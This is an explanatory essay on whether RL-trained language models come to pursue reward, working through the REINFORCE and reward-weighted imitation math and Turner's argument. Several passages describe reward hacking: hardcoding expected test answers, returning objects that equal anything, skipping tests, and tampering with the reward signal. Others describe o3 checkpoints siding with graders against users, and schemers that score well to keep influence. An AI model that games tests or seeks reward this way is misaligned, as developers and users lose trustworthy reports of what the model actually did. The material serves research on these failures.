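# What reward-weighted imitation methods reveal about whether RL policies internalize reward

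## What it would mean for a trained policy to internalize reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine acts, some procedure assigns the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL heavily, and AI safety researchers disagree about what role reward plays in a system after training. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to end up pursuing reward. Others hold that the system simply does more of whatever earned reward, and that reward need not play any part in how it works. The question is difficult partly because "internalizing reward" can mean at least four things, and people regularly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

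### A coding model that passes its tests

Developers who want a model that can program start with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it code. The network can then write Python, but with uneven quality. Later training for a narrower purpose is called fine-tuning, and RL is one kind. The developers give the model a task, such as writing a function that takes a list of users and returns the names of the administrators, and let it make sixteen attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The developers check each rollout with unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Whatever computes the reward is called the grader. In this example the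 grader is a set of tests, but it can also be a human rater, another AI, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

Training changes the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each response in each situation. A language model writes token by token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is the response's log-likelihood, and raising it makes the model more likely to write that response. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of human-written examples. On the coding task, RL raises the log-likelihood of the programs that passed.

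After several thousand tasks, the model passes nearly all its tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls unit tests a proxy for working code, but suppose that these tests are sound and the code does work. The test results still don't show what the model has learned. It may have learned only good habits, such as checking for an empty list, in which case it would write the same code where no tests exist. Or it may have learned those habits and one or more of the following.

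1. The model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it works, carry information about how likely the current attempt is to earn reward. Halfway through the function, a researcher with access to them could tell a doomed attempt from a promising one. This is *success prediction*.
2. The activations carry information about the process that does the scoring, for instance that hidden tests exist and try only three inputs. This is *grader representation*.
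3. Beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what the model does, whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. This is *reward-seeking*. If such a model came to believe that the tests no longer counted, its effort would go elsewhere.
4. The system reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. Between a perfect score for a broken function and a working function with no score, it takes the score. Such a system is a *reward optimizer*.

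The account of reward-seeking follows *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The definition of a reward optimizer comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the essay that started the dispute.

### How the senses come apart

Success prediction does not imply that a model cares about succeeding. A student can know that an exam is going badly and not care about the mark, and a network that has read many bug reports plausibly has some measure of whether code looks broken before RL begins. Grader representation does not imply that a model aims to satisfy the grader, either. Højmark and colleagues discuss *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task, and point out that a model may reason this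 way and then disregard the grader's preferences, or even act against them.

Reward-seeking is closer to reward optimization but still falls short of it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of input a model receives. The same model may follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. If a model writes double quotes because it believes the grader favors them, that doesn't show it would sacrifice a working program for a higher score. And if a model seeks the grader's approval only as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification by the developers, it should stop once the grader can no longer affect that goal.

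Optimizing reward also doesn't imply representing it explicitly. Turner defines a reward optimizer purely by its choices, and allows that one might contain no explicit representation of reward. So the four senses are not successive stages, and finding that a model meets one doesn't show that it is partway to meeting the next.

A policy can earn high reward without any of them. An RL agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, never finishing the race. Another agent learned to run right in a game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. Language models can behave similarly. The shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test to be skipped, out of a narrow learned habit, without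 reasoning about reward.

The essay *Optimisation* (2026) gives a general account of the difference these cases share. Predictions about how to reach an outcome may guide a system's behaviour, as with a hacker looking for a way into a secure network. Or a process outside the system may have selected the behaviour because it reached the outcome, as with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. Some readers objected that the comparison with evolution is loose because gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, has no population of variants to cull. They are right, but the distinction does not depend on the comparison. The search for what works still took place in training, and the trained network need not repeat it.

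### Cheating on the tests and wanting the reward

The boat and the skipped tests are cases of specification gaming, which means getting high reward through a solution the designers did not intend. Writers often call this "reward hacking", but they also use that phrase for a system that targets the reward signal itself, by overwriting the function that computes it or searching for the input that a reward model happens to score highest. Only the second behavior is reward optimization. A coding model can hardcode the answers that the tests expect or return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. Both tricks seem to fit Turner's definition because they produce reward without completing the task, but they don't show what the model would do if passing tests stopped producing reward. A model with an entrenched habit of making tests pass would keep doing so, whereas a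 reward optimizer would stop.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) identifies a further ambiguity in the phrase. Sometimes it means that RL reinforced high-scoring behavior the developers did not want, such as flattery that a reward model overrates. At other times it means cheating on a task set by the prompt, whatever the origin of that tendency. Researchers have produced this second kind without a faulty reward function, by training models on documents about reward hacking. Cheating by a deployed model therefore does not prove that its training rewarded cheating, let alone that the model seeks reward.

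The same essay, from March 2026, adds that its author knew of no observed reward-seekers. Four months later, an Apollo and OpenAI study by Højmark and colleagues reported that checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, saved before any safety training, often side with the grader against users and developers. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the essay reserves "reward-seeker" for a model that cares about reward as an end, while the study also includes models that seek it as a means. But members of the Apollo team judge in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) that present cases probably have no ulterior motive, in which case they would fit the essay's definition too.

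"Wanting the reward" can mean more than one thing. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, distinguish the reward that drives the training update from the copy of it in the log files. A model that edited only the log would get a high logged reward but no reinforcement. A model aiming at the log entry would look the same as one aiming at the update as long as passing tests was the best way to raise both.

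### Turner's essay and the positions since

Turner argued that reward determines how RL training changes a network, through the update rule, and that what the changed network pursues is a separate question. On this view, a standard textbook's definition of RL as learning how to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal doesn't imply that a capable RL-trained agent will have reward as its goal, though many readers thought it did. Turner also predicted that agents trained with policy-gradient methods will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above other things. These methods, such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, estimate from fresh samples what change to the policy would raise expected reward. Turner's point about the definition is hard to fault, but the prediction could still be wrong, and Turner has since revised some of the reasons for it.

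Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. As a test, a reward optimizer would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza unless they were very hungry. But Turner does not equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and sees pleasure as one of many human motives, and a weak one.

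Positions since then differ mainly in what they expect training to produce. Turner expects a collection of context-dependent patterns, such as recognising trash, picking it up and putting it in the can. Each pattern grew because it led to reward in some situation. Concern for reward itself may be one of them, but a minor one.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, takes the reward-seeker more seriously. It calls the reward-seeker a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no roundabout reasoning. Both properties also favour some similar goals, such as having influence over how the deployed model behaves, whether or not that brings reward in the current episode.

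Others worry most about schemers, models that have a long-term aim of their own and score well in training because a high score preserves their influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris treat these as rival hypotheses that training performance may not distinguish. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a "kludge" (a well-balanced mixture of narrower motives) could in principle all earn the maximum reward. A model that cared only about correct code would score slightly lower, because some tests are wrong and passing them also earns reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore compare the candidates on other grounds, such as how simply a network can encode each motive and how much of the pretrained model's behaviour survives RL.

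### RL as weighted copying

Expert iteration is a simpler relative of RL. It discards the failures among the sixteen rollouts, fine-tunes the model on the rest as though people had written them, and repeats. Each round is imitation in which every example has a weight of 1 or 0, and reward-weighted imitation generalizes this to other weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, as supervised learning whose labels are the actions the model took, weighted by how well they turned out. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts REINFORCE and the filtering methods in one family, whose members differ in how many update steps they take before drawing new samples.

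Copying alone can greatly increase how often a model is rewarded. Suppose that before RL the model writes a correct program 20% of the time, a program with hardcoded answers 5% of the time, and a failing program the rest of the time. The correct and hardcoded programs both pass. A model that copied the passing rollouts perfectly would write the correct program 80% of the time and the hardcoded one 20% of the time. Its rate of reward would rise from 25% to 100%, but the ratio of correct programs to hardcoded ones would stay at four to one. No step of this procedure depends on the model representing a test, a grader or a score.

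If a developer fine-tuned a model on a set of essays and gave the best ones double weight, no one would expect the model to want double weight. So if RL is close to weighted copying, the burden of proof shifts to those who claim that RL instils a desire for reward. They have to identify something that RL does and copying does not, or something in the copied samples that would produce this desire.

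The samples may well contain reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite training checkpoints from more than one developer that reason explicitly about what a grader wants, with no special prompting, and a model trained to imitate such rollouts would learn to do the same. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) derives the mathematical resemblance between RL and reward-weighted imitation for REINFORCE with non-negative rewards and samples from the current model, but warns that what PPO and GRPO add, such as clipping large updates, may not preserve it.

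### What each kind of evidence can reach

The training rule determines which behaviour becomes more probable. This can refute the claim that RL yields reward optimizers by definition, but it does not determine which internal mechanism the policy learns, because many mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Arguments from the rule to the learned algorithm therefore depend on assumptions about what networks learn easily, and are only as strong as those assumptions.

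Researchers can test small agents directly by building an environment that separates the reward from the feature that usually accompanies it, then watching where the agent goes. But these agents have never read about reward, while a language model has before RL begins, so the results apply to language models only with caution. Comparisons of expert iteration with policy gradients bear on the burden of proof, though they don't directly test any of the four senses of internalizing reward. If a model trained by expert iteration acquires the same abilities and faults as one trained with policy gradients, nothing specific to policy gradients can explain them. Experiments on rewarded samples also bear on the burden of proof, because they show how much imitation alone can transmit.

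Researchers can look for success prediction and grader representation with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, in which they add or remove the relevant direction in the activations and see whether behaviour changes.

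To say that a model seeks reward is to make a claim about how it would act if it had different beliefs about its grader, so the natural evidence is how it behaves after researchers change those beliefs. These experiments do not show whether the model seeks reward as an end or as a means to something else, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that all the team's results fit both. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is less reliable evidence, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and the written reasoning often does not match the final action.

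Only a model's choices, and many of them, can show that it is a reward optimizer. The experimenter has to make the model choose between reward without the task and the task without reward, in varied settings. The model must believe the offer, and nobody can have told or trained it to prefer reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe similar "honest tests", in which developers credibly promise high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the reward even if doing so loses it later influence, while a model that aims at influence declines it to keep its aim hidden. A single spectacular hack is far from enough evidence, and so is a clean record on ordinary benchmarks, where the model gets the reward by doing the task.

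## How reward enters training as a weight on imitation

Unit tests give each program a score, and an RL algorithm has to use that score to update the parameters of the model that wrote it. The tests have no derivative, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate which token to change. Policy-gradient methods instead multiply the score by the gradient of the program's log-likelihood under the model. The derivation is short and shows how much RL has in common with imitation.

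### The REINFORCE gradient

Take a task with a single decision. The policy π picks action a with probability π(a), and the grader gives that action a reward r(a). For a language model, the action can be a whole rollout. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a),

where the sum runs over all possible actions. To raise J, an algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The parameters affect π but not r, so ∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a). Nobody can compute this sum directly, since it has a term for every program the model could write. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), and substituting this gives

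∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r ∇log π],

where E is the average over samples from π. An algorithm can estimate such an average from a handful of rollouts. For each one it computes the parameter change that would raise the rollout's log-likelihood, multiplies that change by the reward, and adds up the results. This is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992.

Now take a supervised learning problem. A developer collects rollouts from some policy q, gives each a weight r(a), and trains π to maximize the weighted log-likelihood

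L = Σ q(a) r(a) log π(a).

The gradient of L is Σ q(a) r(a) ∇log π(a). When q is the current policy, this equals ∇J, although L and J are different functions because L treats the samples as fixed data and J does not. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that for filtering, where rewards are only 0 or 1, one step of imitating the successes follows the policy gradient divided by the success rate. On a task that the model passes 10% of the time, the imitation step points the same way as the policy gradient step and is ten times as long.

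In both gradients, r is outside the derivative. It scales the update for a program the model wrote, and neither gradient has a term for how the reward would change if the program were different. The scaling is also crude, because the basic method multiplies the gradient of every token in the program by the same number. If a passing program contains a mistaken comment, the update makes both the comment and the code more probable. Over many rollouts this effect averages out if such comments are no more common in passing programs than in failing ones.

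### Holding the samples fixed

REINFORCE takes one gradient step and then draws new samples, which takes a lot of compute when each sample is a long program. Wang and colleagues analyze a generalization called RE(S), which freezes the sampling policy and takes S gradient steps before drawing again, so REINFORCE is the case where S = 1. When S is larger, the steps after the first are no longer policy gradients, because the policy has moved away from the one that produced the data.

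To say what those later steps do, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/π(a)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖π) is zero when p and π agree and positive otherwise. Let the target distribution be t(a) = q(a) r(a)/Z, which is the old policy q reweighted by reward. Z is the old policy's average reward, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weighted log-likelihood L then equals −Z times KL(t‖π), plus a term that does not involve π, so raising L is the same as moving π toward t. Each stage of RE(S) takes S steps toward t, and then the next stage sets a new target.

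If a stage runs until the fit is perfect, π becomes t, and the method is reward-weighted regression. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) gives the exact update for tasks with many successive decisions. The new probability of an action is its old probability times the expected reward after taking it, divided by the expected reward before taking it. For a language model, each decision is a token. Suppose a model is halfway through writing a function, and its completions pass 40% of the time overall but 60% of the time when the next token is "return". Perfect fitting makes "return" 1.5 times as probable at that point.

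A policy can improve without fitting the reweighted target perfectly, which real training rarely does. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) shows that a new policy earns more reward than the old one if it is closer to the target, as measured by a suitably weighted KL divergence. For the one-decision case, Wang and colleagues prove that RE(S) converges to the best action for any fixed S, if the learning rate is not too large and the starting policy gives every action some probability. In the long run, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. The choice of S affects only the length of an initial phase.

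That initial phase can be very long, and stale samples sometimes help during it. One of Wang and colleagues' simulations has three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.89, and the policy starts with probabilities 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. The policy has one adjustable number per action, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The policy gradient changes each logit by the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. By that formula, the second action's logit initially rises about sixteen times as fast as the best action's, because the policy samples the second action 200 times as often. REINFORCE therefore favors the second-best action for a long time before it recovers. Fitting the reweighted target closely avoids this problem, because the target always raises the best action's odds relative to every other action.

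The theorem behind this simulation covers the case where the best of K actions starts with a small probability x. REINFORCE then needs at least on the order of (1/x)^(K − 1) steps, while RE(S), with S of order 1/x, needs about (1/x) log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.001, these come to a million and about seven thousand steps, ignoring constants. The proofs assume a single decision, a separate logit for each action and unlimited samples. Wang and colleagues leave open which of the results carry over to language models.

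### Three actions, worked through

Suppose a coding model has three approaches to a task. It uses the first 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, and the resulting programs pass the tests with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 1. We can treat these pass rates as rewards. As Russo points out, a reward between 0 and 1 can always be read as a probability of success, so keeping only the programs that pass leads to the same target as weighting each approach by its pass rate.

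Multiplying each approach's probability by its reward gives 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. These sum to 0.34, the overall pass rate, and dividing each by 0.34 gives 0.412, 0.294 and 0.294. By Bayes' rule, 0.412 is the probability that the model used the first approach, given that the program passed. A second round multiplies the new probabilities by the same rewards.

| Policy | First approach | Second approach | Third approach | Expected reward |
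|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
| After one round | 0.412 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.524 |
| After two rounds | 0.157 | 0.281 | 0.562 | 0.734 |
| After three rounds | 0.043 | 0.191 | 0.766 | 0.870 |

Each round weights the policy by r again, so after k rounds the probability of an action is proportional to π₀(a) r(a)ᵏ, where π₀ is the starting policy. Brun and Sun (2026) derive this formula in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* as a special case of a formula for longer tasks, where the expected rewards change from round to round.

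Under this formula, two behaviors with equal reward keep their original ratio throughout training, as the correct and hardcoded programs did earlier. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and Brun and Sun prove convergence only to the best action among those the initial policy already takes. If a model never tries overwriting the test file, the reward it would have earned by doing so has no effect on training.

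Convergence is fast when the best action earns clearly more reward than the others. Brun and Sun's bound for one-step tasks guarantees that the example comes within 0.01 of the maximum reward after ten rounds, though seven are enough. Progress is much slower when the top two rewards are close. Russo considers two actions that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, each chosen half the time. One round of imitating successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the way to the best possible rate, 0.505.

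One round of full reweighting raises the expected reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean, as Ghosh and colleagues show. In the three-action example, the gain is 0.0624/0.34, or 0.184, which matches the table. A policy that always takes the same action has no variance in its reward, so it learns nothing from reweighting.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding 1 to each reward changes the rewards for the three approaches to 1.2, 1.5 and 2. One round of full reweighting then gives them probabilities of 0.627, 0.224 and 0.149, which are close to the model's starting probabilities. Measured by the original rewards, the average rises by 0.047 instead of 0.184, because the gain is the variance of the rewards divided by their mean, and adding 1 raises the mean from 0.34 to 1.34 without changing the variance.

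Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the expected policy gradient. The constant contributes c times the average of ∇log π. Over samples from π, this average is Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a), the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero. With one logit per action, the gradient in the example is −0.098, 0.032 and 0.066 under either set of rewards.

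The cancellation requires samples from the current policy. After the first step on a frozen batch, the samples still come from q while the policy has become π, and the extra term no longer vanishes. In Wang and colleagues' setting it equals c(q − π). When c is positive, the term raises the logits of actions that have become less likely than under q and lowers the logits of those that have become more likely, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point. A larger c pulls harder. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version: subtracting a baseline from every reward is equivalent to adding a KL term that pushes the policy away from the sampling distribution if the baseline is positive and pulls it closer if the baseline is negative. Adding 1 to every reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of −1, so it pulls the policy closer.

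This limits what a network could learn about its reward from REINFORCE. Rewards of 0 for failure and 1 for success produce the same expected updates as rewards of 100 and 101. The network can therefore learn from those updates only how its actions compare with each other, not the level of the reward. By the same argument, rewards assigned at random have no expected effect in this idealized setting.

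### From Dayan and Hinton to language models

Weighted imitation dates back to at least 1997, when Dayan and Hinton treated RL as a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical technique that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model to it. They showed that expected reward never falls from one round to the next. Peters and Schaal developed the idea into reward-weighted regression in 2007. Štrupl and colleagues later settled an open question by proving that the method reaches the best policy if policies can represent any distribution over actions exactly. Advantage-weighted regression, introduced in 2019, uses weights that grow exponentially with an action's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline.

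Language-model researchers took up the same scheme in STaR and ReST-EM, both forms of expert iteration. STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then fine-tunes it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximization, similarly fine-tunes a model on its own solutions, using pass/fail feedback to select them.

Expectation-maximization needs positive rewards, but many tasks have negative ones. Replacing plain rewards with exponential weights solved this problem, but it can change which action training favors. Štrupl and colleagues show that Peters and Schaal were wrong to claim otherwise. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The first action has the higher average reward. With weights of exp(r/0.2), however, its average weight is about 12 and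 the second action's is about 67, so training favors the second.

A high threshold for success has the same defect. In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo finds that raising the threshold speeds up learning at first, because the one very good action exceeds it more reliably than the rest. Beyond a certain point, the threshold favors actions with erratic results, and average reward falls.

### A lower bound on expected reward

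So far the link between imitation and RL has depended on fresh samples or repeated rounds. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect them for a single fixed dataset, using an inequality long known in RL. Write the expected reward of π in terms of samples from q:

J(π) = Σ q(a) [π(a)/q(a)] r(a).

For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio π(a)/q(a) gives

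J(π) ≥ Σ q(a) r(a) log π(a) + constant.

The sum on the right is the weighted log-likelihood L. When rewards are either 0 or 1, L is the ordinary fine-tuning objective on the samples with reward 1. So a developer who fine-tunes on curated data raises a lower bound on expected reward, even if nobody involved thinks of the curation as a reward.

The inequality x ≥ 1 + log x is an equality only at x = 1, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that supplied the data. In the three-action example, after one full round, the bound puts the expected reward at no less than 0.41, and the true figure is 0.52. For a policy that always takes the third approach, the true figure is 1 but the bound is minus infinity, because the data contain successes from the other two approaches, which this policy gives probability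 0, and log 0 is minus infinity. Imitating a fixed dataset therefore can never lead a policy to drop an approach that sometimes succeeded. Dropping one requires new samples or a change in the weights.

Qin and Springenberg's title can be taken to mean that fine-tuning is more like RL than it looks, or that RL is more like fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on well-chosen essays, as in the earlier comparison, raises a lower bound on an expected reward, which is the chance that the model writes something the curator would keep.

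### The KL penalty and Bayes' rule

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, study the objective

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. With it, the best policy is proportional to

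π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

In the three-action example, β = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.449, 0.234 and 0.318, and the weaker penalty β = 0.2 gives 0.099, 0.127 and 0.774. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum has the same form as reward-weighted regression. Since rᵏ equals exp(k log r), k rounds of full reweighting give the KL-penalized optimum for the reward log r with β = 1/k. Adding a constant to every reward changes the result of reweighting but not the KL-penalized optimum, because there it multiplies every term by the same factor.

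Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward takes the place of the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. They argue that RL without the penalty damages a model's fluency and diversity, while methods that approach a similar posterior without RL work well, and they conclude that RL is not a good framework for thinking about fine-tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more cautious about the result. It treats convergence to the posterior as a limiting result that only suggests what happens in practice, and notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some regularities in training, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original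 model.

Even where the Bayesian description is exact, it describes the policy's output distribution. The training algorithm carries out the update, and the trained network need not contain a prior, a likelihood or a reward. Anyone with both the original and trained policies could calculate the reward, up to a constant, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of trained to original probabilities, but they would be doing that calculation outside the network.

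### Where policy gradients and weighted imitation part

Reward-weighted imitation is exactly equivalent to plain REINFORCE with non-negative rewards and fresh samples, but not to the algorithms developers use on large models.

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so below-average samples get negative weights. In the three-action example, subtracting the mean turns the rewards into advantages of −0.14, 0.16 and 0.66. On fresh samples, the expected gradient stays the same, as shown above, but individual updates change. When the model samples a program from the first approach that earned 0.2, the update makes that program slightly more probable with plain rewards but less probable with advantages. A negative weight has no counterpart in imitation, because no distribution can give an action a negative probability.

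GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. If all sixteen attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training, whereas a filter would keep all sixteen as examples to copy.

Negative weights can destabilize training when the samples are old. A term such as −0.14 log π(a) grows without limit as π(a) goes to zero, so an algorithm that keeps training on an old batch can keep raising its objective by making the same bad response ever less likely. With fresh samples this stops, because a response the model no longer gives soon disappears from the data. Le Roux and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on old samples of its own answers to grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Uncorrected REINFORCE helped at first and then collapsed, until most of the model's output was degenerate.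 Fine-tuning on the right answers alone was stable, but it improved accuracy less than their own method, which also learns from the wrong answers.

The usual correction for stale samples is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model drew it. In expectation, this restores the true policy gradient. It also removes imitation's pull toward a frozen target, but that pull is useful when a correct answer has become improbable. Imitation would reinforce the answer at full strength, while importance weighting barely reinforces it because its ratio is near zero. For long responses, the ratio is a product of many per-token ratios and can vary greatly. Le Roux and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, using plain imitation for good samples and importance weights, capped at 1, for bad ones.

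PPO instead uses clipping, so a rewarded response stops contributing to the update once it has become more than, say, 20% more probable than when the model produced it, however high its reward. A similar limit applies to penalized responses as their probability falls. The implied target may also differ. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), drawing on the analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, gives PPO's target as proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected reward after an action and τ is a constant. Because this expression does not include the old policy's probabilities, the three-action target with τ = 0.5 would be 0.129, 0.234 and 0.637 no matter how often the model had used each approach before.

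The training data furthest from fresh samples is a dataset that other people wrote. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations as a policy gradient. The implied reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. This division gives enormous weights to the demonstrations the model is least likely to produce, just enough to offset how rarely it would produce them itself. Without the division, a policy gradient would hardly ever reinforce them.

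Wu and colleagues cancel the division by token probability by multiplying each token's loss by that probability. This one-line change raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 18.0%. But when Zhu and colleagues applied the change to LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 medical questions, average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty raised it to 42.0%. Neither dataset contained rewards, so the weighting alone made a large difference to what the models learned.

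### The same probabilities from different networks

Baselines, importance weights and clipping all change the number that multiplies ∇log π for a given sample. In methods from filtering to GRPO, reward therefore affects the network only by scaling how strongly training reinforces or suppresses behavior the model has already produced.

The multiplier does not determine which computation produces the behavior after training. Two networks could both choose among the three approaches with probabilities 0.043, 0.191 and 0.766, one because it has acquired a strong preference for the third, and the other because it estimates how likely each approach is to pass the tests. On the training tasks, their rollouts and rewards have the same distribution, so no formula in terms of π and r distinguishes them. On a new task where only the second approach passes, the first network still uses the third approach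 and fails, while the second network switches if its estimates are still accurate. The second network has success prediction, and if its estimates are based on beliefs about what the tests check, it is also reward-seeking.

The convergence proofs do not help to choose between these networks, because they include no shared computation that could represent anything. Wang and colleagues give each action its own logit, and Štrupl and colleagues let the policy take any value in any situation. A language model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so an update on one coding task also changes what the model does on others, including tasks with no tests.

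The multiplier is the same for both networks, but ∇log π differs because it depends on the computation each network already performs. A rewarded step tends to strengthen whatever contributed to the sampled action. The update can strengthen the influence of a network's estimate of success if that estimate helped it pick the approach that passed, or it can strengthen a fixed habit if the habit led to that choice. Which is more likely depends on what the network learned before RL and on what gradient descent can easily build from it.

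## Arguments from the training rule to what the model learns

Turner argues against expecting RL to produce reward optimizers, based on what an agent is thinking about when the reward arrives. The case for expecting reward-seeking instead depends on which kinds of thinking lead to high reward across many tasks.

### Turner's strengthening argument

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens the computations that contributed to the action, and early in training those computations respond to trash and cans. The robot does not yet know what the button does, so it has no computations about pressing the button to strengthen. It may later learn what the button does, but by then trash-related motives drive its decisions, and pressing the button would put no trash away. A robot that understood its own training would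 have a reason to avoid the button, because reinforcing itself for button-pressing would make it collect less trash in future.

Reward can become an agent's goal only if thoughts about reward already influence some of its decisions when the reward arrives. Turner grants that this can happen. If a person bites into a pizza because it will activate their reward circuitry, the reward may strengthen that thought, and after enough such meals the person may come to care about reward for its own sake. But Turner claims that most agents don't start out thinking this way.

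The premise is too strong if taken strictly, because training can also build new computations. Turner amended the essay in November 2022 to allow for this. The remaining claim is that gradient descent extends existing computations more readily than it builds new ones, much as an animal that already flees wolves can quickly learn to flee bears.

One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that heads for red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Another objection is that RL is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, even if that policy is to seize the reward button. The theorems behind this guarantee, like the convergence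 proof for weighted imitation, assume that the agent tries the relevant actions, but a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Neither reply shows that reward optimization is unlikely. The essay also covers only policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the environment. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and points to agents that learn how to learn.

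### Models that already know about reward

In December 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would have to form early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system has no information about reward at that stage. He also rated reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. A language model learns about RL from text before its first RL update. If it sometimes reasons about reward, and the reasoning helps it score well, RL can strengthen that reasoning through the mechanism the essay describes.

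Turner gives two further reasons. Models are trained on many texts in which clever AIs always seek reward, and a model that learns to represent itself as a clever AI may behave the same way. It also looks easy to deliberately train a model to prioritize reward. Developers could tell it to maximize a numerical reward, collect the resulting rollouts, and train on them with the instruction removed. This second reason is only indirect evidence about ordinary training, where nobody gives the model that instruction.

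Turner still predicts that RL will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and has published conditions that would prove this wrong. A credible published result would have to show that an RL-trained system prefers getting more reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks. The preference must come from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

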